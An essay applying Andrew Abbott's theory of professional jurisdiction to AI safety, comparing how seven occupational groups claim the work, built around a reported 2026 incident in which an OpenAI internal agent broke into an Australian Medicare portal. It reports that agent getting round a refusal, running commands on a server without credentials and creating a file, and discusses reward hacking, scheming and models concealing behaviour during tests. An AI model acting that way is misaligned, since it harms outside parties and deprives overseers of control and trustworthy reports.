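# Which professions claim AI safety work, and whose expertise is recognised

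## What does it mean for a profession to own a kind of work?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through faults, misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. No single occupation does it. Machine-learning researchers, who build the models, do some of it, as do specialists in "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the limits its developers or users intend. Safety engineers from older industries, computer-security staff, ethicists, auditors and lawyers also claim a share. In most countries anyone may offer to do the work, but companies still have to decide whom to hire and whose objections can stop a product. Legislators have started to decide whose signature counts, as California's did in their 2026 laws on AI audits.

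Sociologists have long studied disputes of this kind among older occupations. *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, a survey by Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, opens by quoting Andrew Abbott's line that professions "heal our bodies, measure our profits and save our souls". Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built his theory on the question of who gets to do these tasks.

### Jurisdiction

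In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott used *jurisdiction* to mean the recognised link between an occupational group and a kind of work it controls. Surgeons have jurisdiction over operations because hospitals give them the work, patients expect them to do it, and the law punishes other people who try it. Abbott started from the tasks, whereas many earlier writers had defined a profession by features such as a licence, an association or a code of ethics. Professions compete for overlapping tasks, so when one group gains a task, another usually loses it or has to share it. New technology keeps this competition going because it creates tasks that nobody owns yet and weakens some groups' hold on old ones.

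Abbott divides professional work into three parts. *Diagnosis* sorts a messy situation into a category the profession knows how to handle. *Treatment* is the action that goes with the category. *Inference* is the reasoning in between, which a practitioner needs when the category does not settle what to do. A doctor needs very little inference to treat a broken wrist and a lot to treat an unexplained fever. Abbott thought a profession's security depended partly on how much inference its work involves. Work with almost none is easy to write down as a routine and hand to cheaper staff. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, recounts how library cataloguing went from an esoteric skill to a clerical one in this way. Work that is nearly all inference is also insecure, because outsiders cannot see why they should trust the practitioner's judgement.

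All three parts rest on a body of general knowledge, and Abbott put this *abstraction* at the centre of his definition of a profession. Any occupation can get a licence or write a code of ethics; beauticians and estate agents have done so. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study*, he argued that only abstract knowledge lets a group redefine its problems and seize new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. A group with a general enough idea of illness can find illness where others had seen bad behaviour. Most of the groups around AI safety have a similarly general idea. "Hazard", "threat", "misalignment" and "liability" can each cover almost any incident with an AI system, so several groups can easily claim the same incident.

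Groups press their claims in three *arenas*. In the workplace, habit and convenience decide much of who does what, and official boundaries blur. Experienced nurses, for example, end up doing things that officially only doctors may do. In public opinion, a group tries to get people to take for granted that a certain problem is its problem. In the law, it asks legislatures, courts and regulators for exclusive rights, which are hard to win and tend to last. A group can do well in one arena and badly in another.

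### How disputes end

Abbott called an arrangement that ends a dispute for a time a *settlement*. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) lists six kinds from his book. A group would normally prefer *full jurisdiction*, where it takes the whole task. One of Abbott's case studies is about personal problems such as grief and anxiety. In nineteenth-century America, these belonged to the clergy, if to anyone. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists later took them over, and Abbott headed the end of his chapter on the case "The Clergy Surrender".

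In *subordination*, one group controls the task and another carries out parts of it under direction, as nurses have done under doctors. The controlling group has to defend its control, because subordinates learn the work by doing it. Sako and colleagues recall that radiologists objected when X-ray technicians began to interpret results, and that pathologists objected between the 1940s and the 1960s when laboratory workers offered diagnoses. In *intellectual jurisdiction*, a looser arrangement, the group keeps control of the knowledge and lets others practise. American psychiatrists did this for a time with psychotherapy, while psychologists and social workers did much of the treating.

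The remaining settlements need less hierarchy, or none. In a *division of labour*, two groups split the task, as accountants and lawyers did with tax. Under *advisory jurisdiction*, one group may interpret or comment on work that another controls, as the clergy came to do with medicine and psychiatry. In a *division by client*, groups do similar work for different people, as when physicians once looked after the upper class, surgeons the middle class and apothecaries the poor.

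Abbott treated these mostly as outcomes and paid less attention to which of them a profession would choose. Sako and colleagues took up that question for lawyers and digital work. They distinguished "protective" control, where a profession shields its work from outsiders, from "connective" control, where it works with other professions as equals. Using online job adverts from 2014 to 2020, they compared traditional British law firms with a newer type of firm that non-lawyers may own, Britain with the United States, and the legal sector with other sectors. Lawyers or their assistants tended to take on the digital tasks where control was more protective, while employers looked more to data scientists and other non-lawyers where it was more connective. Adverts record what employers ask for and may be a poor guide to who does the work. Still, the pattern suggests that technology alone does not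 decide who gets a new task.

### Closure, boundary work and expertise

Other sociologists put more weight on exclusion. *Closure* means rules that keep people without a given credential or registration out of the work. Eliot Freidson, in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), stressed how far doctors had won the right, with state backing, to control their own work and that of the occupations around them. Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), described professions as market projects that standardised their training to create a recognisable service and then limited who could sell it. Closure can protect both the public from quacks and the incomes of existing practitioners, so it is difficult to infer the motive from the rule.

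To exclude anyone, a group must first define who is outside its field. In a 1983 article, Thomas Gieryn coined the term *boundary work* for arguments that mark some people or methods as inside a field and others as outside it. His best-known case is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and empirical when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and above mere usefulness when contrasting it with engineering. People arguing over what counts as "real" AI safety may well also change their definition depending on whom they are distinguishing themselves from.

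In a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses, Gil Eyal distinguished experts from expertise, which Abbott's theory tends to treat as one. Experts are the group of people who claim a task, while *expertise* is the whole network that gets it done, including instruments, concepts, institutions and people without credentials. In Eyal's case, the parents of autistic children supplied a good part of the expertise. The distinction matters for AI because finding out why a system misbehaved takes the system itself and its activity logs as well as skilled people. First-rate experts without access to either have very little expertise in Eyal's sense.

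### The seven contenders

The groups in the table overlap, and each has internal disagreements. "Auditors" is the loosest label, covering accountants, people who check algorithms for bias, and evaluators, who test a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

| Group | What it sees as the problem | Typical method | Usual credential | Already a licensed profession? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Flaws in a model's data, objective or training | Experiments, benchmarks, retraining | Doctorate or published research | No |
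| Alignment specialists | A system that pursues goals or uses means its developers did not intend | Tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour, study of a model's internals, changes to training | Research record, fellowships, a post at a laboratory | No |
| Safety engineers | Hazards that arise from the whole system, operators included | Hazard analysis, functional safety (keeping the risk from control failures tolerable), safety cases | Engineering degree, sometimes a functional-safety certificate | In part: American states license engineers, with wide exemptions for those in industry |
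| Security professionals | Attackers, and weaknesses they could use | Threat modelling, penetration testing, red teaming (testing a system by acting as an adversary or careless user), monitoring | Industry certificates, work experience | Mostly not, though Singapore licenses firms that sell penetration testing |
| AI ethicists | Harm, unfairness and unaccountable power over the people affected | Impact assessment, bias studies, interviews, philosophical argument | Doctorate in philosophy, social science, law or computing | No |
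| Auditors | Claims about a system that nobody independent has checked | Examination of evidence against stated criteria | Accountancy licence for accountants; nothing common to the rest | Accountants yes, the others no |
| Lawyers | Breached duties and exposure to liability | Interpretation of law, advice, contracts, investigations | Law degree and admission to practise | Yes |

Only lawyers and accountants have well-established closure, and neither group gained it through expertise in AI. By Abbott's own test, though, the last column is a poor guide to the strength of a profession's claim. Alignment specialists have no licence, but their very general idea of what can go wrong may be worth more to them for now than a licence would be.

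### One incident and seven diagnoses

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

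OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of a vast number of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for reporting security flaws. According to the email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

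The answers below illustrate, in Abbott's terms, how each of the seven groups would handle this. Except for the statements of named people and organisations, they are inferences from each group's usual methods.

A machine-learning researcher would probably look first at training. If training rewarded finished answers more than it punished getting round a refusal, one would expect roughly this behaviour, and the treatment would be a different reward or a better-sealed training environment. An alignment specialist could study the same run and classify it more broadly, as pursuit of an assigned goal by unauthorised means. The specialist would then investigate whether the model does this in other settings and whether it conceals it. OpenAI had by then adopted the alignment vocabulary as company policy. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026,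 set up a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour.

Security staff see the case as unauthorised access to a weak server. They would patch the portal, look for others like it and monitor agents while they run. Much of this happened. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that Services Australia's security team began hardening its systems within days of reading the email, and that the government told departments to review the cybersecurity of outdated systems. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security concluded that organisations need dedicated monitoring of what their agents do.

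Security specialists did not all agree on what had happened. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Alexander Martin, 2026) described archived code in which the site itself pointed to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that this was a hack in the normal sense. The documents tabled in November weaken that reading. The lack of a login may have played a part, but running instructions and creating a file on someone else's server goes further than following a link, and Services Australia staff confirmed that a vulnerability existed.

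A safety engineer might care less about the agent's tendencies or the portal's flaw than about how few barriers stood between them. An agent with its safeguards off had a live connection to other people's computers, and the company's records did not reflect this until almost two months later. The engineer would want a hazard analysis before the run, an independent means of stopping it, and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An ethicist would ask who carried the risk and whether they had agreed to it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access took place during internal training and evaluation, so an Australian public service became part of an experiment without agreeing to it. The ethicist would recommend limits on tests that affect outsiders, and some say for the people affected.

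An auditor would ask for the agent's activity logs and check OpenAI's account against them. When Alexander Martin wrote in late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the logs, so outsiders had to rely on summaries. Outsiders can still find some evidence without them. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the evaluation laboratory Transluce had found traces on the open web of agents, apparently OpenAI's, attempting a crude and unsuccessful hack of a US Department of Education site. Transluce also found activity against other agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

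Lawyers would want to know whether anyone had committed an offence or broken a duty to report. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether there had been an offence, and in November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The legal solution is to create the missing duties. A government review suggested several options, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

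The delay shows how one fact can lead to different treatments. Sharma took it as evidence that monitoring was missing, while the government saw a missing legal duty and proposed to require rapid notification. Both may be right, but the two treatments create work for different people.

All three of Abbott's arenas appear in this case. In the workplace, security staff got the job largely because the email went to them. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government's specialist body, heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In public, people argued over whether to speak of a hack, a rogue agent or a badly configured website. In the official arena, the *Terms of Reference* for the review, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, combine two diagnoses: "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task, resulting in a cyber incident". The department led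 the review together with two cybersecurity authorities, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

By November the alignment vocabulary had reached the government's planned legislation, which would make companies report "misaligned behavior". Using that vocabulary does not assign the work to alignment specialists. The government assigned independent assessments of models to the AI Safety Institute, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked it to "set clear capability requirements" for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Such a requirement would fall short of a licence, but closure often begins this way.

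### Where the theory fits badly

Abbott's theory is better at identifying where groups will compete than at predicting who will win, because it has a great many variables and no formula for weighing them, as the 2019 review points out.

It also took shape around occupations that had already organised themselves. Most of the groups claiming AI safety work have no licence, no register of members and no body that could strike anyone off. Sako and colleagues note that settlements with an emerging profession tend to be interim steps rather than final arrangements. They cite fieldwork in which data scientists never started a jurisdictional conflict, because their profession was still forming. Two groups may therefore avoid conflict only because neither has much to defend yet.

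Abbott's contests between professions require groups distinct enough to win or lose, but in AI safety the groups can overlap, and a change of job title can move someone from one to another. One person can hold a doctorate in machine learning, sit on an alignment team and spend the week on red teaming. At OpenAI, the security team documented what the company classed as misaligned activity.

The most serious difficulty is probably the employers. Doctors and lawyers historically had many clients, and no single patient could tell the medical profession what counted as an illness. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models. They hire many of the specialists and decide who may see the models and the logs. In its framework for reporting misalignment, OpenAI decided as company policy which behaviour its staff would investigate and disclose as misalignment. Alignment researchers have no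 professional body that can overrule it.

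## Is AI safety part of machine learning or a specialism of its own?

Most alignment specialists trained in machine learning and use its methods, so the boundary between them and the people who build models is probably the hardest one to draw. Some researchers see no need to draw it. They regard safety as part of doing machine learning well and expect whoever builds a system to make it safe. Others think that alignment raises problems which normal product development leaves unsolved, and that somebody has to work on those problems full time. People also disagree about what "AI safety" covers in the first place, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *What Is AI Safety?*

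### Safety as machine-learning work

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes AI safety in machine-learning terms. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned imagined superintelligent machines, which they thought were unnecessary to the argument and likely to make it imprecise. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

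Sometimes the designer writes the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker (a *negative side effect*), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (*reward hacking*). Sometimes the designer knows the right objective but cannot check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to answer a question about every object. This is the problem of *scalable oversight*. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. A robot that learns by experiment might put a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure of *safe exploration*), and one that learned in an office might act dangerously on a factory floor (*distributional shift*).

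The remedies came from machine learning too. To limit side effects, for instance, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The simplest version measures how much the room has changed from its starting state, but a robot trained that way would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although it is unclear what "nothing" means when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

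In Abbott's theory, which the paper does not use, this is how a group takes over a problem. Amodei and colleagues reclassified a worry from philosophy as a set of faults in objectives, data and learning, which machine-learning researchers know how to work on. The paper also helped to found a specialism, because it described several of the problems as little studied and called for research on them. Some of its authors then made careers in that specialism. Dario Amodei went on to run Anthropic. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

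Yann LeCun has made a more combative case for leaving safety to the people who build AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta when he gave the interview *Yann LeCun* to TIME. He argued that designing a reliable turbojet takes much more expertise than imagining hundreds of ways for one to blow up. In a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about superhuman alignment today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects safety to come through repeated refinement, as it did with cars and aircraft, with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. In Abbott's terms, LeCun thinks diagnosis takes little skill and wants authority to go to those who can supply the treatment.

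The comparison has some force, since nobody could have made jet engines reliable before they existed. But it assumes that mistakes stay survivable. TIME's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers, and people who fear human extinction doubt there would be a second try. The comparison also assumes there is plenty of time. LeCun called language models an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level intelligence, and in *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation with Manyika, he still maintained that they lack a proper model of the world and the ability to plan. That view has become harder to defend, because agents built on such models now carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare portal.

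LeCun's remedy is to hard-wire a system's objectives so that it cannot produce an output that breaks them. He thinks writing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay on his proposed design, replies that writing them is the hard part. One module of the design determines what the system will treat as good or bad, and nobody yet knows how to specify it so that the system is controllable and kind.

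### Why alignment might need specialists

A product team usually improves a model by measuring its average performance on tasks people want done. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment differs in two ways. First, capability researchers need only show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it will not do certain things, even when somebody pushes it to. Second, average performance is the wrong measure where rare failures do most of the damage. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the alignment researcher is mainly interested in the other 0.1%. A capable model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so even a pass can be weak evidence.

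According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), conventional software methods are not enough for AI safety because they rely on people having explicitly programmed how the system controls itself. A trained model has no such program to inspect. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak concluded that AI safety will not solve itself.

A machine-learning researcher could accept all of this and still not regard AI safety as a separate profession. Amodei and colleagues could already cite a large machine-learning literature on robustness and safe exploration. The argument for specialists seems strongest for failures that customers would never notice. A company has a strong commercial reason to fix a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but much less reason to look for behaviour that occurs rarely or only when nobody seems to be watching.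 OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare incident, which suggests that such failures can stay hidden. But a security team found it, so the case supports paying somebody to look for these failures more than it supports hiring alignment specialists in particular.

### Recognition without a licence

Alignment developed largely outside universities. Transformer traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and whose writings drew in many of today's researchers. Until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. People in the field set up their own places to train, publish and get funding.

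Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community developed and sustains itself. An *epistemic culture* is the set of practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They analysed four sites where they thought these practices took place: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that the activities that recruit people also produce and spread the community's ideas. They illustrated this with a hypothetical student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. Such people take their shared assumptions with them into companies, universities and policy organisations. Many of those assumptions come from the study of threats to human survival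 and from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good it can. Money also mattered. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and the community outlasted the fund's collapse.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues gives a convincing account of how people enter the field, and insiders describe much of it in the same words. *Building the field of AI safety*, which encourages readers to take up such work, credits deliberate recruiting and training with much of the field's growth. The study is weaker evidence on whether the community is unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth. Machine learning has its own backers and orthodoxies. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the journal issue that carried the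 study, who think a small group of industrialists limits what mainstream computer science can publish. The safety community's beliefs may also be true even if they spread through prizes and reading groups.

AI safety researchers have hardly replied to the paper. When somebody posted its introduction on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, one reader complained that the main point was hard to find, and nobody disputed the findings. Critics have used the paper more, as in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Ahmed's criticism also seems to have sharpened. According to a summary by the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed explains in an interview that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community.

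AI safety has no licence, so newcomers have to show their competence in other ways, usually starting with a fellowship. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for outsiders, notes that most of the programmes it lists require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine-learning publications. But many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. The choice of projects also shapes what the next researchers will know. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes the projects of four programmes, reviewed in December 2026, as bets by senior people on where the field should go.

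Forum reputation is another credential. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have won "significant trust" from its existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that having a job in alignment is not enough. This is a kind of closure, although people who are kept out of the forum can still do the work. Papers also count as credentials, often as preprints or forum posts. Krueger found that non-academic safety researchers gave several reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues, including not knowing how to write machine-learning papers. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises the community for giving more status to original research by individuals than to building organisations.

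A job at a laboratory is probably the strongest credential, because it can bring access to models that outsiders cannot examine. In Eyal's terms, that access supplies a missing part of the expertise. The job also gives the employer some control over what the specialist publishes. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications.

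Insiders find these signs more persuasive than outsiders do. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, rediscover old methods because they ignore academic venues. Other critics have compared research on "scheming", where a model covertly pursues aims of its own, with ape-language research fifty years ago, in which a close-knit group over-interpreted what it saw. Transformer, which reports both complaints, is itself close to the field. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is a harsher, satirical account of a country that passes over its aviation experts and pays new graduates and bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. It does not do justice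 to the reasons specialists give, but it suggests how little a fellowship may mean to people used to older kinds of safety work.

### How many people work on it

In the latest detailed count, from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical work and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The same person counted about 400 people in 2022.

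These figures are guesses made separately for each organisation. One group appeared twice on the technical list. The count credited Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 people, but a researcher there put the figure nearer 18. A member of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Deciding who counts as safety staff is a bigger problem than adding them up. The count covers organisations that visibly work on AI safety, and it included 15 technical staff at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI, according to a summary of her column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Growth in six months cannot plausibly explain a jump from 15 to 200. Someone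 who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher but spends half her week on alignment may be in one total and missing from the other. If safety is part of building models well, this kind of head count cannot measure it.

One estimate from spring 2026 was that fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count. Organisations had too few experienced researchers to mentor them.

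### What stricter norms would require

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Researchers would *preregister* their hypotheses (record them before seeing the results) and release their code, data and models unless they could document a reason to withhold something. They would report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. They would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result behind any major safety claim. They would also keep an up-to-date register of their remaining uncertainties, with numerical estimates. Journals, funders and laboratories could score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. A high score would mean that outsiders can check the claim, but would not certify any AI system as safe.

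Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how far present practice falls short. Nine discussed their own limitations, but only one met the standard for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also did the coding alone, and the measure is harsh because a paper can cite only checks finished before it was published.

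Four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red teaming or robustness, where such testing is the topic. None of the papers on interpretability or on training models from human feedback reported any. This is also awkward for the specialists, because if attention to the worst case is what separates alignment from ordinary machine learning, most of the sample does not meet that standard.

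A field might want such norms simply because a false assurance of safety is dangerous, but there is also a professional motive. Peer review and credentials win scientists much public trust, as Transformer observes, and alignment researchers gave up some of that trust when they built their own institutions. A demanding code would give outsiders a reason to believe them, and its standard of proof would set alignment apart from the rest of machine learning.

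Following Navaie's code would also slow researchers down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere, and an adversarial replication could easily take three months. Researchers also cannot promise to release a model that their employer owns. Navaie allows exceptions for commercial secrets and dangerous information, and accepts that whoever adopts the code first is at a disadvantage. The exceptions may well cover the most capable models, where outside checks would matter most.

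### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the laboratories' research, which challenges both claims to expertise. The builders' claim rests on having made the systems. A turbojet engineer has authority from knowing turbojets in detail, but people who direct models to write the code and run the experiments may have much less of that first-hand knowledge.

Alignment specialists have a similar problem with their own methods. Forecasting is one of the four practices that Ahmed and colleagues placed at the centre of the community. Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published in late November 2026, includes comments from about five people with knowledge of the field. One said that AIs are now superhuman at forecasting and suggested having them estimate the odds of a crash at Anthropic. If anyone can get a better forecast from a model, skill at forecasting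 is no longer much of a reason to consult a specialist.

Junior jobs may disappear first. By spring 2026 safety organisations already preferred people who needed little supervision, and progress in AI was shifting demand further towards senior staff. cleverhack's additions in November included a paid Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Two entries on a list are weak evidence, and many programmes still take beginners. But if the shift continues, both groups will lose the jobs in which people learn the work.

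People would still have to judge whether a model's work on other models is honest, which would leave the specialists with an important task. In Abbott's scheme, a model that does research under human direction looks rather like a subordinate, as X-ray technicians were to radiologists. Unlike the technicians, however, a model assigned to alignment research may have the very faults that the research is meant to find, and if it can hide bad behaviour during a test, it might also be able to produce misleading results. Barak, in Windows on Theory, expected that an "AI scientist" would not solve safety, though he deliberately stated his opinions without hedges and was writing in January 2025.

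AI safety could instead become part of ordinary machine learning if companies can get dependable safety research from their models on demand. Developers could then include it in their normal work, and companies could employ fewer specialists. A lot depends on whether people can check such research with much less effort than doing it themselves. This may be possible for a bug fix or a failed test, but it is far less obvious for a claim that a model will never deceive anyone.

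### One profession or two?

Alignment researchers and other machine-learning researchers are not very distinct at present, since they share their training, most of their techniques and many of their employers. The sociologists Rue Bucher and Anselm Strauss argued in 1961 that a profession is a loose alliance of segments, each with its own sense of mission and its own circle of colleagues. Alignment fits that description better than Abbott's picture of a rival profession, because someone who studies reward hacking is generally still a machine-learning researcher, just as a paediatrician is still a doctor.

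Safety specialists differ from other machine learning researchers in what they worry about, whose approval they seek and, at least in aspiration, how much proof they demand. These differences could make safety work a separate profession if employers or regulators required something like Navaie's code. They could also fade as university departments take up the subject, which has already begun. The separation is clearest at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which were set up to work free of a laboratory's commercial pressures, and at METR, which tests frontier models. But METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the laboratories, and much of the money in this part of the field comes from donors with ties to effective altruism.

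## Do AI ethicists and AI safety researchers compete for the same work?

AI ethicists study topics such as biased algorithms, surveillance, misinformation and the treatment of workers. Many would say they too are trying to keep AI systems from causing harm. Whether that makes them AI safety researchers depends on how people define the term, and the definition can affect who gets grants, conference places and invitations to advise governments.

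### A wide or a narrow definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on both racial bias in an algorithm and whether a model could help terrorists.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but their complaint is about practice. Philosophers distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people think they are using, from an *operative* concept, which governs how they apply a word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found a narrower operative concept in how the field describes itself. The Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A 2021 research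 agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine-learning safety with an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Ahmed's study of the community also described its members as concerned with catastrophic long-term events. Quotations like these show that some prominent people use the narrow concept, but not how common that usage is.

One of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's two arguments for the wide definition is that it explains why the field's existing work belongs together. Most technical safety research uses present-day models and applies equally to large and small harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing safety research.

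They also argue that the wide definition would reduce harm more. They imagine one research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and another that automatically prioritises future catastrophes. They conclude that the first community would prevent more harm.

This comparison almost guarantees its result, because a community that ranks everything correctly will do better than one that works under a restriction. Real funders and governments don't rank everything correctly, which gives the narrow definition a good case. People harmed by a biased hiring tool can complain, sue or talk to journalists, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims who can do so. A field that reserves no place for catastrophes might therefore neglect them even if everyone sincerely tried to judge projects on their merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work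 on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it deserved, though they suspect it deserves no more than other work. Somebody who expects dangerous AI within a few years will find that alarming, and a definition can't settle which of them is right about the risk.

Present harms have also become harder to separate from the risks of future systems. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case already did the kind of thing that alignment researchers used to discuss as a future danger.

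Ethicists have their own reasons to hesitate, because the Safety Conception leaves out work that does not aim at reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say this excludes much research on power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed. Studies of bias would count as safety work, but much of ethicists' other research would not. In Abbott's theory, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not use, "harm" could help safety researchers claim more work, rather as "illness" did for medicine. But they intend the wide definition as an invitation, and they want the two groups to publish in the same places and laboratories to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The "safety" label may be worth less than it was, since the British and American governments have both dropped the word from the names of their AI institutes.

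### How separate are the two groups?

If AI ethics and AI safety were one field, one would expect their members to write papers together fairly often. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using the 102,329 papers in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept papers that matched at least one term, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else.

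The final sample contained 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms and as pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms. The two groups were almost equal in size, and 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers in the sample.

The collaboration analysis covered the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. Among them, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' shares but is counted only once in the total. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within a group, so the separation is considerable.

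The two fields also overlap in the same data, where 51% of these repeat authors had used both vocabularies, 27% only safety terms and 22% only ethics terms. Matching a keyword is a weak sign of belonging to a field, and one paper on "transparency" could move a safety researcher into the mixed group. Still, the sample is hard to describe as two camps when half of its established authors are in that group.

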